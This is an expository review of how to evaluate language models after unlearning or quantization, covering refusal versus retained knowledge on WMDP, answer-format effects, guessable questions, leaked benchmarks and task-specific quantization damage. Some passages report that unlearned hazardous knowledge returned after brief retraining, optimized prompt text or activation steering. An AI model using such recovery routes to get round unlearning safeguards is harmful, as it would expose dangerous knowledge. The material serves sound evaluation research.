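A model can refuse to give an answer it knows. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B the 3,668 questions of WMDP in two formats. In the letter format, the prompt listed four options and told the model to reply with only a letter. In the open format, the model saw no options and wrote its own answer, and the researchers asked each question several times. Llama refused in 10% of its open-format replies and Qwen in about 1%, but both almost never refused in the letter format. Llama picked the right letter about as often on the questions it usually refused in the open format as on the others.

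Llama refused less often in the letter format because of the instruction to reply with a letter, not because of the list of options. The group tested this on 154 questions that Llama usually refused in the open format but answered correctly in the letter format. They measured refusal by the probability that the reply would begin with "I", the first word of 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. With the options but no instruction, this probability was about 0.5. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the right letter to about 0.75.

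They then disabled the ten attention heads (small components that move information between words) that contributed most to the answer letter. In Llama, the probability of the right letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the effect is small and did not appear in Qwen.

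Epifantsev and colleagues compared two question formats rather than a model before and after modification, but their result also matters for before-and-after comparisons. If a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse dangerous questions, its score on open questions will fall as it would if the model had lost the ability to answer, while its score on multiple-choice questions may not change. The open-question score measures what a user who asks openly will get, and the multiple-choice score measures the knowledge the model retains. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting both.

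### Scoring by letter and by text

The choice of format can even reverse the conclusion about an unlearning method. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, scored the same multiple-choice questions by letter and by text. These are the multiple-choice and cloze formats from the first section, except that when scoring by text they divided each option's log probability by its number of tokens. Without the division, long answers would be at a disadvantage, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer.

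Researchers briefly retrained models that had unlearned hazardous biology to see whether the knowledge would return. When scored by letter, the models tended to recover the original model's accuracy, which suggests that unlearning had only hidden the knowledge. They did not show the same recovery when scored by text, especially the models trained with negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that trains a model away from unwanted answers. Putting specially optimized text before each question, instead of retraining the model, gave a similar result, with accuracy of 53.9% by letter but 26.3% when the model wrote its own answer.

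In another experiment, they measured how often a short added text could make a model give the right answer to WMDP questions. They tested the original Zephyr-7B and versions unlearned with RMU and NPO, using three marking rules. The table shows how the unlearned models' success rates compared with the original's:

| Marking rule | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Right letter is more probable than the other three letters** | slightly lower | slightly lower |
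| **Right letter is more probable than any other token** | much lower | much lower |
| **Model writes out the right answer** | lower | higher |

The first two rules both score whether the model gives the right letter, and they differ only when its most probable next token is not one of the four answer letters. Much of the apparent forgetting under the second rule may therefore mean only that the model is less likely to start its answer with a letter. A developer using the third rule would conclude that NPO had made the knowledge easier to extract.

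Feng and colleagues set two requirements for an evaluation of unlearning. It should add as little information to the model as possible, and it should reflect the ways people will use the model. They also recommend that evaluators:

- state how much information the test could have put into the model;
- report results for several answer formats side by side;
- test whether the model has memorized the material, and treat this as one-sided evidence. If it has, unlearning failed, but if it hasn't, it may still know the content.

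They acknowledge that their experiments cover few unlearning methods and only academic benchmarks. The results show that the conclusion can depend on the format, but not how often it does.

Which format's score matters most depends on why the model was modified. When the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, reliable success in one format is enough to show that the knowledge remains, as long as the model isn't relying on cues in the answer options. Someone who compresses a model for a product should give most weight to the format the product uses. If the product needs an answer letter and the compressed model no longer writes one, users are worse off even if the model knows as much as before.

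### Checks that separate the causes

A good task lets the experimenter test these explanations. The simplest check is to use a second answer format, but some questions depend on their options. Epifantsev and colleagues had to reword 394 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, for instance because "Which of the following genes" makes no sense without a list. The experimenter also needs the unmodified model's score in the second format. The 26.3% in Feng and colleagues' experiment could be a poor result if the model had scored 60% in its own words before unlearning, but not if it had scored 27%.

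Another check is to put a few worked examples in the prompt. If they close most of the gap between the two models' scores, the modified model probably scored lower because it no longer followed the expected format. The examples must be the same for both models and must not reveal anything about the tested answers.

Experimenters should also count the replies that contain no usable answer. Suppose that a model writes its own answers to 1,000 questions:

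| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 600 | 450 |
| **Wrong** | 380 | 270 |
| **Refused, empty or unreadable** | 20 | 280 |
| **Accuracy on all questions** | 60% | 45% |
| **Accuracy on usable answers** | 61% | 63% |

Accuracy fell by 15 points, but the modified model's usable answers were as accurate as before. Its true score would be 45% if it would have got all 280 missing answers wrong, and 73% if it would have got them all right. That range includes the original 60%, so these results don't show that the model lost any knowledge. Accuracy on usable answers can also mislead, because a model might decline mainly the questions it would have got wrong. The experimenter can check for this by looking at the unmodified model's accuracy on the same 280 questions.

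*Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* shows why these counts matter even when the score comes from a forced choice. It describes a model trained to suppress internal directions associated with cybersecurity. The model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 43.0% to 26.8%, close to chance, while its MMLU score fell only from 64.6% to 60.3%. But when the model had to write answers to 100 cybersecurity prompts, 91 answers were empty. Suppressing random directions instead left 90 empty, so the empty answers had little to do with which directions were suppressed. The low forced-choice score is therefore poor evidence that the model selectively lost its knowledge of cybersecurity.

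A control task can show whether the format is the problem. It has the same layout, instructions and marking rule as the real task, but trivial content, such as choosing which of four words names a colour, so the unmodified model should get nearly everything right. Suppose the modified model scores 80% on the control because one reply in five is unreadable, and its score on the real task falls from 60% to 48%. Since 80% of 60% is 48%, the format problem could explain the whole fall if it affects both tasks equally.

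But it may not affect them equally. An unlearned model that goes wrong only on hazardous biology, as gemma-2b-it seems to, would pass a control about colours. A better control for such a model stays on the topic and puts the answer in the prompt. For example, a passage could say that researchers first found a virus in bats, and the question could ask which animal they first found it in. A model that can read but has forgotten its biology will still answer correctly. If the modified model answers incorrectly, the modification has disrupted its answers on the topic, and a low score on the real task doesn't show that the model lost the facts.

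### Training both models before the test

The most thorough check is to give both models the same short training on the task before testing them, so that an unfamiliar format doesn't put either at a disadvantage. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training questions for five passes, at three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. They then tested the resulting 1,464 models on held-out questions.

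They tested whether the training made different benchmarks rank the models in a more similar order. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average tau rose from 0.52 without the training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 88% of model pairs, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

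Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary testing measures a mixture of ability and preparation for the test, while their method measures a model's potential. They don't intend to replace ordinary testing, which shows how a model performs as it is. Their study compared different models, not modified models with their originals, so it is only indirect evidence that the method can be used to judge the effect of a modification. The researchers also excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as no improvement in over 20% of the models, so the method may work less well on other tasks.

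When an experimenter suspects that a modification changed how a model answers, it helps to fine-tune both the original and the modified model on the benchmark's training questions before comparing their scores. If a code-tuned model then catches up with its original, it probably had not lost much capability. If it still scores lower, it has lost more than familiarity with the format. This method requires a set of training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack, and access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service.

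This check is the wrong one when the training could teach the capability again. Zhang and colleagues used between 1,000 and 50,000 training questions per benchmark. A model that had lost its arithmetic could relearn much of it from that many questions, and the comparison would then measure how easily the model relearns arithmetic rather than whether it had kept the ability. The same training could also repair damage from quantization, so the result would mislead a company that plans to use the compressed model without further training.

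In tests of unlearning, fine-tuning can raise the score even when the training data leaves out the forgotten facts. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of them. Its accuracy on questions about other invented authors rose significantly. Phi-1.5 had no earlier training on those authors, so it must have learned patterns that the questions share.

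Relearning is a less plausible explanation when a score recovers after very little training. Feng and colleagues cite a study by Łucki and colleagues in which a model scored 64.4% on hazardous biology before unlearning, 29.9% afterward, and 62.4% after further training on five examples of material it was supposed to retain. Five examples can't teach hundreds of biology facts, although they might teach a model to answer in the right format or to exploit cues in the options.

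An experimenter can estimate how much the training teaches by running the same training on a model that never had the knowledge. If an unlearned model rises from 30% to 60% and the model without the knowledge rises from 30% to 45%, the training can account for 15 points of the recovery, and only the other 15 are evidence that the unlearned model kept some of the knowledge.

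## Can a task be passed without the capability it tests?

A score can also stay high when the capability is gone or was never there. If an unlearning method removes everything a model knew about hazardous biology and the model still answers half the questions correctly, the experimenter may conclude that half the knowledge survived. If quantization destroys a skill and the score barely changes, the compressed model will seem undamaged. One cause is a shortcut, a cue that lets a model find the right answer without the knowledge the question is meant to test. Another is a leak, where the model saw the test questions during training.

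### Removing the guessable questions from WMDP

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had to deal with shortcuts when they tried to keep a model from learning hazardous biology at all. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with such material filtered out, and compared their scores on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. These models differ in their training text rather than in a later modification, but the comparison works the same way.

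The group looked for guessable questions by showing three other models only the four answer options. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right one 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. All three were right on 405 questions (31.8%), compared with about 20 expected from independent random guessing. In one published example, about an enzyme that copies the influenza virus's genetic material, the right option is the longest and most detailed of the four.

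Removing the 405 shortcut questions left 868, which the group calls WMDP-Bio Robust. Its own models scored as follows:

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No filter** | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| **Strong filter** | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| **Weak filter** | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The strong filter dropped every training document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, and the weak filter used a classifier to readmit some of those documents in the last stage of training. The strong filter's two subset scores imply an overall score of 39.3%, so one of the figures in that row is slightly wrong.

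The robust set has fewer cues than the original but probably still has some, because a question was removed only if all three models chose the correct answer without seeing the question. Llama 3.3 70B did so on 696 questions. Subtracting the 405 that were removed leaves 291 correct answers on the remaining 868 questions, or 34%, which is still well above chance.

### How far shortcuts raise the floor

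Suppose that a model knows no biology but gets all 405 shortcut questions right and guesses the rest:

(405 + 868/4) / 1,273 = 48.9%

O'Brien and colleagues do not report this figure, which is calculated from the published counts. It is an upper bound on how much the 405 questions could raise such a model's score, because a small model would miss some of the cues that three larger ones found, and the larger models probably used some biology to make their guesses. Still, gemma-2b-it, which Farrell and colleagues used for their unlearning experiments, scored only 44.0% on these questions before modification.

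The group also tested always choosing the longest option, which certainly requires no knowledge of biology. This strategy scores 46%, which is also higher than gemma-2b-it's score. If an unlearned model scores 46%, an experimenter therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the model knows any biology. Reordering the options doesn't remove the length cue.

### Scoring without the options

The group's other repair was a completion-style (cloze) version of the test, with each answer's probability adjusted for its length. Some questions make no sense in this form, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option. The group used OpenAI's o3 model to identify these questions and excluded 197, which left 1,076. They call this set verified, although the check rests on one model's judgement. Epifantsev and colleagues had to reword twice as many questions as this group excluded.

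Scores were much lower on the completion version. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 46.3% on it, compared with 72.4% on the full multiple-choice test and 64.6% on the robust questions. The group's unfiltered model scored 36.3% on the completion version, and its filtered models scored at about chance.

The completion version also reversed the ranking of two methods. On the robust multiple-choice questions, filtering did slightly worse than circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text. On the completion version, filtering did slightly better.

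In another test, the group added numbers to the models' activations, choosing the numbers so that the models would answer 32 other questions correctly. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, but it didn't work on the completion version. Thirty-two questions can't teach a model much biology, and O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the models had learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. An experimenter with only the multiple-choice scores might have thought adding the numbers had recovered hidden knowledge.

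Shortcuts explain only part of the drop between versions, because the task is also harder when the model can't compare the options. The lower scores also leave less room to measure a loss, since the unfiltered model is only 11 points above chance on the completion version. With 1,076 questions and a flip rate of 10%, the minimum detectable effect is 2.7 points, so a modification would have to remove about a quarter of that margin for the test to reliably detect the loss.

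### Tests for shortcuts

The most common test is to hide the question and show the model only the answer options, which works on almost any multiple-choice benchmark. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that models tested this way did significantly better than always giving the most common answer in 11 of 12 cases, and that larger models tended to do better than smaller ones. Newer benchmarks have the same problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy without the image or the question on MMMU Pro, a test about images with ten options per question, where random guessing would score 10%. It also notes that a model that can use such cues doesn't necessarily do so when it sees the whole question.

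When a model answers correctly without seeing the question, that doesn't always mean the question is faulty, either. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read 180 pieces of written reasoning from three models that had seen only the answer options of school science questions. Some of the reasoning was shallow. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. The engine was the right answer, but the question was about reactions that give off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model no longer found the answer.

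More often, the models recalled facts about the options or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of cases where it answered correctly and 9% where it answered wrongly. Reconstructing a question this way takes knowledge of the subject. The models' written reasoning passed several consistency checks, but it may not reflect how they chose their answers.

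*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for auditing benchmarks that uses this distinction. The tool flags a question only if at least two of three strong models answer it from the options alone and the question they infer differs from the real one. The best automatic judge agreed with human labels on 82% of validation questions, so an experimenter should still read the flagged questions before removing them.

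Always choosing the longest option shows how many multiple-choice questions can be answered from length alone, and it doesn't require a model. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, used this test to investigate why some knowledge seemed to come back after unlearning. They removed cybersecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B and then trained it on other facts from the same field. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 test questions on which accuracy rose (52%) and in 1 of the other 7 (14%). A difference at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The result is a reason to check for length cues, but it doesn't establish that they caused the recovery.

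One of their examples contains a cue that a test with the question hidden would miss. The question is what the "-max_len" setting does in LibFuzzer, a program that tests software with random inputs. All four options mention a maximum, but only the right one mentions a length. Someone who has never heard of LibFuzzer can match "len" to "length", but only if they see the question. An experimenter can catch cues like this by rephrasing the question without the telltale word and checking whether the model still answers correctly.

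Rewriting the wrong options to match the right one in length and detail removes other cues, but it can introduce new faults. The *BenchMarker* audit found that MMLU-Pro's extra options, which a language model wrote, made the test harder. But some were implausible, and some questions ended up with more than one right answer.

The most direct way to remove cues in the answer options is to hide the options. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), researchers have mostly tested unlearning with multiple-choice questions, which means that much of the evidence on it comes from tests that show the options. A compromise is to let the model reason about the question before it sees the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared five ways of presenting questions, with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to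 how well the models performed in use, as long as the models reasoned only before seeing the options.

### Do shared shortcuts cancel out?

An experimenter might object that these cues don't matter in a before-and-after comparison. The unmodified and modified models are given the same cues, so subtracting one score from the other should remove any inflation.

The subtraction does preserve the direction of the change if both models use the cues equally well, but it makes the loss look smaller. Suppose a model knows half the answers on a test of 1,000 four-option questions, and a modification then destroys all of its knowledge. The table compares a test without shortcuts to one on which both models can solve 300 questions from cues alone:

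| | No shortcuts | 300 shortcut questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 62.5% | 73.8% |
| **After** | 25.0% | 47.5% |
| **Fall** | 37.5 points | 26.3 points |
| **Knowledge that seems to remain** | none | 46% |

The last row applies the know-or-guess formula to both scores. An unlearning method that worked perfectly would seem to have left almost half the knowledge in place. On a retained task, the same cues would hide damage.

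If a share *c* of the questions can be solved from cues alone, the measured fall in score is 1 − *c* times the fall on the remaining questions. If 405 of the 1,273 WMDP questions were of this kind, a loss would look about two thirds as large as it was, and the full set would have no more power to detect it than the other 868 questions alone.

The actual results don't fit this simple picture. In O'Brien and colleagues' table, the strong filter lowered the score by 24.2 points on the shortcut questions and only 8.5 points on the robust ones. For the weak filter, the falls were 16.5 and 9.3 points. Part of the reason is that the unfiltered model had much further to fall on the shortcut questions. Dividing each fall by the unfiltered model's margin above chance gives a fairer comparison:

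| Share of margin above chance lost | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong filter** | 50% | 47% |
| **Weak filter** | 34% | 51% |

By this measure, the shortcut questions understate the weak filter's effect but not the strong filter's. This is probably because many of the 405 questions can be guessed only by a model with some knowledge of biology, for instance by inferring what the question was. Filtering removes that knowledge too. Shared shortcuts therefore hide part of a loss mainly when they rely on cues that need no knowledge of the subject, such as length. Reporting the shortcut and robust questions separately lets readers see which case applies.

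Even the direction of the measured effect can be wrong if the modification changes how well a model uses cues. O'Brien and colleagues trained some of their filtered models on deliberately false biology texts and expected the models' scores to fall further, but on many of the tests the scores rose. False texts shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that this training made the models more attentive to biological terms and better at exploiting cues.

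### Leaked test questions

A model that has seen a test during training may recall the answers instead of working them out. This is called contamination, and it can affect even the unmodified model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models by giving them a few solved examples and one new question, then letting them continue writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the right answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

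To show how much leaks may have raised a score, the paper marks every reproduced question as wrong. This lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the drop exaggerates the problem. Only the roughly 20% of questions that ERNIE did not reproduce could still count as correct, so it must have answered about 86% of those correctly, compared with about 92% of the ones it reproduced. It may have memorized some of the others as well, since the paper counts only exact matches. For a before-and-after comparison, leaving the reproduced questions out for both models is better, because marking them wrong would shrink the difference between the models, just as shared shortcuts do.

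Leaks don't have a constant effect, so they can distort a comparison in either direction. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, inserted five copies of the mathematics test GSM8K and the programming test MBPP near the start of a further training run of 25 billion tokens. They did this with four models of up to 4 billion parameters and trained matching models without the leak. The contaminated models' scores jumped at first, then fell back to about the level of the clean models' scores as training continued. Someone who took the baseline score during the jump would have concluded that the later training damaged the model's mathematical ability.

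The researchers then post-trained both versions of each model on data without any test questions, and the advantage returned. The contaminated models outscored the clean ones by more than 2 points in all but one case, and by up to 4 points. Suppose both versions score 40% before post-training, and afterwards the clean one scores 50% and the contaminated one 54%. An experimenter who has only the contaminated model would credit post-training with a gain of 14 points, although 4 of them depend on the contamination.

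After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the advantage appeared only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, a smaller advantage also appeared on HumanEval and GSMPlus, which had not leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret this as real improvement. The evidence from GSMPlus is weaker than it looks, because its questions are altered versions of those in GSM8K, and remembering the originals might help. The error margins also exclude variation between training runs, which could matter for differences of 2 to 4 points.

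The modification itself can expose the model to test questions. If the fine-tuning data contains them, the training loss falls and the benchmark score rises, as they would if the model had improved. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that no measurement from the training process can distinguish the two cases, and suggests testing on withheld versions of the benchmark or on questions written after the training data was collected.

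Altered questions are the easier option, but a lower score on them is ambiguous. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks lowered the success rate of Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0% and that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models may have been relying on memory, or the changes may have made the tasks harder. More specific evidence of memorization came from a music task. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated all four vocal ranges that the hidden marking program checked, although the instructions gave none.

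A before-and-after comparison can avoid this ambiguity by giving both models both sets of questions. Suppose that pruning lowers a model's score from 80% to 79% on the published questions and from 66% to 58% on new ones. The new questions may be harder, which would explain why the unmodified model scores 14 points lower on them. But both models answered the same new questions, so the 8-point fall between them is evidence of damage that the published test did not detect. The new set can be fairly small. If 10% of the answers change between right and wrong, about 120 questions are enough to reliably detect a fall of that size, and if 20% change, about 250 are enough.

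## Which tasks reveal unintended damage?

Experimenters can find side effects only in the abilities they test, so even a test with sound questions can miss damage. Those who remove dangerous biology knowledge from a model often check its MMLU score, although most of MMLU has nothing to do with biology. A company may test a compressed model on short English questions and then sell it to lawyers who use it to read long contracts in Polish.

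### Near, far and mechanism-specific tasks

Retained tasks differ in how close they are to the target. When the target is dangerous biology, general biology is a near task, and law or arithmetic is a far one. Damage is most likely on near tasks, because the unlearning method has to remove some facts while keeping others that share their words and concepts. A model that can no longer explain how a virus becomes more infectious may also be unable to explain how a vaccine works. A lower score on a far task suggests that the modification has harmed the model more broadly.

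To choose tasks for testing a compressed model, experimenters have to consider how compression affects its calculations, because compression has no target that a task could be near to or far from. Rounding the weights makes every calculation slightly less exact. The damage should be greatest on tasks where small errors can build up, such as those with long inputs or long chains of reasoning, and on tasks the model barely got right before, which may include those in languages that were rare in its training text.

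Suppose that a model gets each step of a maths problem right 99% of the time, that one wrong step spoils the answer, and that quantization lowers the 99% to 98.5%:

| | 5-step problems | 50-step problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 95.1% | 60.5% |
| **After** | 92.7% | 47.0% |
| **Fall** | 2.4 points | 13.5 points |

The damage to each step is the same, but it is much easier to detect on the longer problems. Real models sometimes correct their mistakes, so the true difference is probably smaller.

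### How an average hides a collapse

Even a well-chosen set of tasks can mislead if the experimenter looks only at the average. In this invented example, a model takes an exam with 50 questions in each of 40 subjects, before and after it unlearns dangerous biology:

| | Questions | Before | After | Losses | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General biology** | 50 | 70% | 30% | 22 | 2 |
| **The other 39 subjects** | 1,950 | 70% | 70% | 97 | 97 |
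| **Whole exam** | 2,000 | 70% | 69% | 119 | 99 |

The overall score falls by one point. If losses and gains were equally likely, at least 119 of the 218 flips would be losses about 10% of the time, so the fall isn't significant. But in biology the model drops almost to chance. The p-value for biology alone is about 1 in 56,000, which is convincing even though any of the 40 subjects could have produced such a result by chance.

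In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues quantized Llama-3.1-405B to 4 bits with AWQ, a method that tries to protect the most important weights. The model's average score on six benchmarks fell by 5 points. Nearly all of that drop came from IFEval, the test of following simple instructions, where the score fell from 76.2 to 47.5. No other score changed by more than 1.4 points, and the average on six older benchmarks rose slightly. An 8-bit version of the same model, made with a method called SmoothQuant, lost 42 points on MMLU-Pro but only 6 on IFEval.

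Storing weights with fewer bits does not inevitably cause either collapse. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025) argue in *“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?* that poor tuning of the quantization methods explains many of the large losses in earlier studies. Their 8-bit version of the 405B model lost 0.8 points on average across the six benchmarks, and their 4-bit version scored 88.0 on IFEval, against 87.7 for the original. The collapses that Lee and colleagues found are therefore better evidence about two particular quantized models than about quantization in general. A company that uses one of those models still needs to know about its weakness, which the average would not reveal.

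### Where quantization does the most damage

Most studies of quantization have used inputs under 2,000 tokens. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. They tested two Llama-3.1 models (8B and 70B) and three Qwen-2.5 models (7B, 32B and 72B), each in its original form and after five kinds of quantization. In some of the 9,700 test examples, the model had to find a short piece of information hidden in a long text in English or one of 25 other languages. In others, it had to judge claims about a whole book, write a biography, or write a story that met a list of conditions.

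The two 8-bit methods lost 0.2 and 0.8 points on average (the paper is inconsistent about which method lost more), and the three 4-bit methods lost 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. The worst losses were much larger. With BNB-nf4, a 4-bit method, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points on the multilingual search task, while Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6. Losses at 4 bits grew with input length, averaging up to 23 points across the models at 128,000 tokens.

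One model seems to account for most of BNB-nf4's poor average. Mekala and colleagues report that the method lowered Llama-3.1 70B's overall score by 32 points but raised the 8B model's by 0.6. If the five models count equally, the 70B model accounts for 6.4 points of the 6.9-point average drop. The cause may be a fault in the set-up, as it may be for the 70B model that Kübler and colleagues tested. Both groups used vLLM, so the test is worth repeating in another program. The result matters in practice either way, because BNB-nf4 is the default 4-bit method in some widely used software.

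The study also shows that a hard task can fail to reveal damage. The original models scored about 30% on the claims about books, where guessing would score 25%, so their scores had little room to fall. In the biographies, the losses were largest for the most famous people, probably because the original models knew little about the obscure ones. Part of the loss on biographies came from the models more often writing nothing that a marker could check, rather than from errors. This happened in 29% of cases with the original Llama-3.1 70B and 52% with the BNB-nf4 version.

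Kurtić and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion from one of the same search tests, RULER. Their 4-bit models lost 1.7 points at 8B and 1.1 at 70B. But they averaged over inputs from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, so the short inputs could have diluted a loss on the long ones. Tuning may explain some of the disagreement, since Kurtić and colleagues did not test BNB-nf4, which did the most damage. It can't explain all of it, because both groups tested the same quantized Llama models for two of Mekala and colleagues' five methods.

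How well a model handles a long input depends on the input's content as well as its length. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of unmodified models, compared scores on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens with scores on inputs of up to a million. Several models lost more than 40% of their score on finding information and answering questions, while many lost much less on understanding code. An experimenter whose only long task is understanding a code repository could therefore miss a weakness in finding information.

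Long chains of reasoning also expose damage that shorter ones don't. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, trained original and quantized models to write their solutions in the same step-by-step format, so that trouble with the format would not look like lost ability. They then compared the models on GSM8K, where a few steps are usually enough, and on the harder problems of MATH. With 4-bit AWQ, the scores changed as follows:

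| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1 8B** | 80.0% | 79.5% | 50.7% | 46.4% |
| **Qwen2.5 3B** | 81.4% | 79.7% | 63.3% | 56.0% |
| **Qwen2.5 1.5B** | 68.2% | 61.1% | 43.7% | 25.6% |

A developer who tested the 8B model only on GSM8K would have concluded that it had lost almost nothing. Li and colleagues also looked for the first wrong step in each failed solution. Quantization mainly added errors in choosing or carrying out a method. These errors tended to come early and make the later steps wrong too, as in the invented 50-step problems.

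The largest losses the group reports are the least reliable. On AIME, a set of competition problems, it reports losses of up to 100%, but the original models solved at most 11%. All the scores are multiples of 1/90, so the models that lost 100% gave between two and four right answers before modification and none after.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, compared kinds of task more systematically, with 76 quantized models and 11 benchmarks. They measured what share of its above-chance score each model kept. With 4 bits, models of 7 to 14 billion parameters kept between 87% and 99% overall. With 3 bits, the kinds of task separated:

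| Model and method, 3 bits | Commonsense | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B, simple rounding** | 60.2% | 33.5% | 24.1% |
| **Llama-3-8B, SPQR** | 93.6% | 85.5% | 86.4% |
| **Qwen3-0.6B, GPTQ** | 55.3% | 15.5% | 20.9% |
| **Qwen3-14B, GPTQ** | 93.7% | 83.6% | 86.4% |

The GPTQ and SPQR methods choose the rounded weights more carefully. Commonsense tasks lost the least in every row. Lee and colleagues point out that compression research has relied heavily on older benchmarks. Several of these test common sense, so they may understate the damage.

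Zhou and colleagues also offer an explanation for the uneven damage. They treat the original model's internal values as a signal and the errors from rounding as noise, and split the ratio of the two into three parts:

signal-to-noise ratio = *M* + *S* − *N*

*M* is the size of the weights relative to their rounding errors, *S* is how strongly a task activates the original weights, and *N* is how strongly it activates the errors. All three are in decibels, a logarithmic scale, so they can be added together. *M* is the same for every task because the weights are the same, but *S* and especially *N* differed between ordinary text, commonsense questions and maths problems run through the same 3-bit models. The same rounding errors can therefore do more harm on one task than on another.

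Results from other languages depend heavily on the model. When Mekala and colleagues used 4-bit methods on the multilingual search task, English lost between 2.1 and 4.6 points. With BNB-nf4, other widely used languages lost 14 points and rarer ones 8.4, so the rarest languages were not always the worst affected. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three families of models on five tests in Bangla. Llama and Qwen models lost at most 2.5 points on any test, but the GPT-OSS models collapsed:

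| Bangla test | Chance level | GPT-OSS before | GPT-OSS after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU** | 25% | 36.9% | 23.3% |
| **CommonsenseQA** | 20% | 44.0% | 18.8% |
| **OpenBookQA** | 25% | 58.4% | 26.8% |
| **PIQA** | 50% | 64.1% | 49.7% |
| **BoolQ** | 50% | 53.9% | 50.9% |

The quantized models score at about chance on all five tests. The fall of 3 points on BoolQ looks harmless only because the original models scored just 3.9 points above chance. To find out whether the damage is specific to Bangla, an experimenter would have to give the same models the same tests in English.

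For some languages, the unmodified model is too weak for any comparison. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), quantization lowered a small model's score on translated Yoruba questions from 30.1% to 21.4%, but guessing would score 50%. The original score was so far below chance that it suggests the model had trouble with the answer format before quantization.

### Does recovery on one task predict the rest?

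Testing every ability separately takes a lot of work, and it would be unnecessary if a few scores could predict the others. *Recovery-on-the-Line* (Sawmya, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they can, using recovery, the share of the original model's performance that a quantized model keeps. If recovery on one task is a linear function of recovery on another, an experimenter who knows the line needs to test only one of the two. Earlier research had found that models' accuracy on familiar data and on unfamiliar data often follows a straight line. The paper reports the same pattern for recovery after quantization, and names GPTQ and QuIP as typical quantization methods.

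Zhou and colleagues' results let us check how useful such a line would be. Across their 25 combinations of model and method at 3 bits, the shares kept on commonsense and reasoning tasks correlate at 0.94 (calculated from their published figures). Without simple rounding, the most damaging method, the correlation is still 0.85. This supports *Recovery-on-the-Line* and means that one commonsense score is usually enough to tell a badly damaged model from a mildly damaged one.

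It isn't enough to show how well a particular model still reasons, however. The straight line that best fits these 25 results is typically off by about 7 points, and some pairs of models differ by much more:

| Model and method, 3 bits | Commonsense kept | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ** | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| **Llama-2-13B, simple rounding** | 88.6% | 61.5% |

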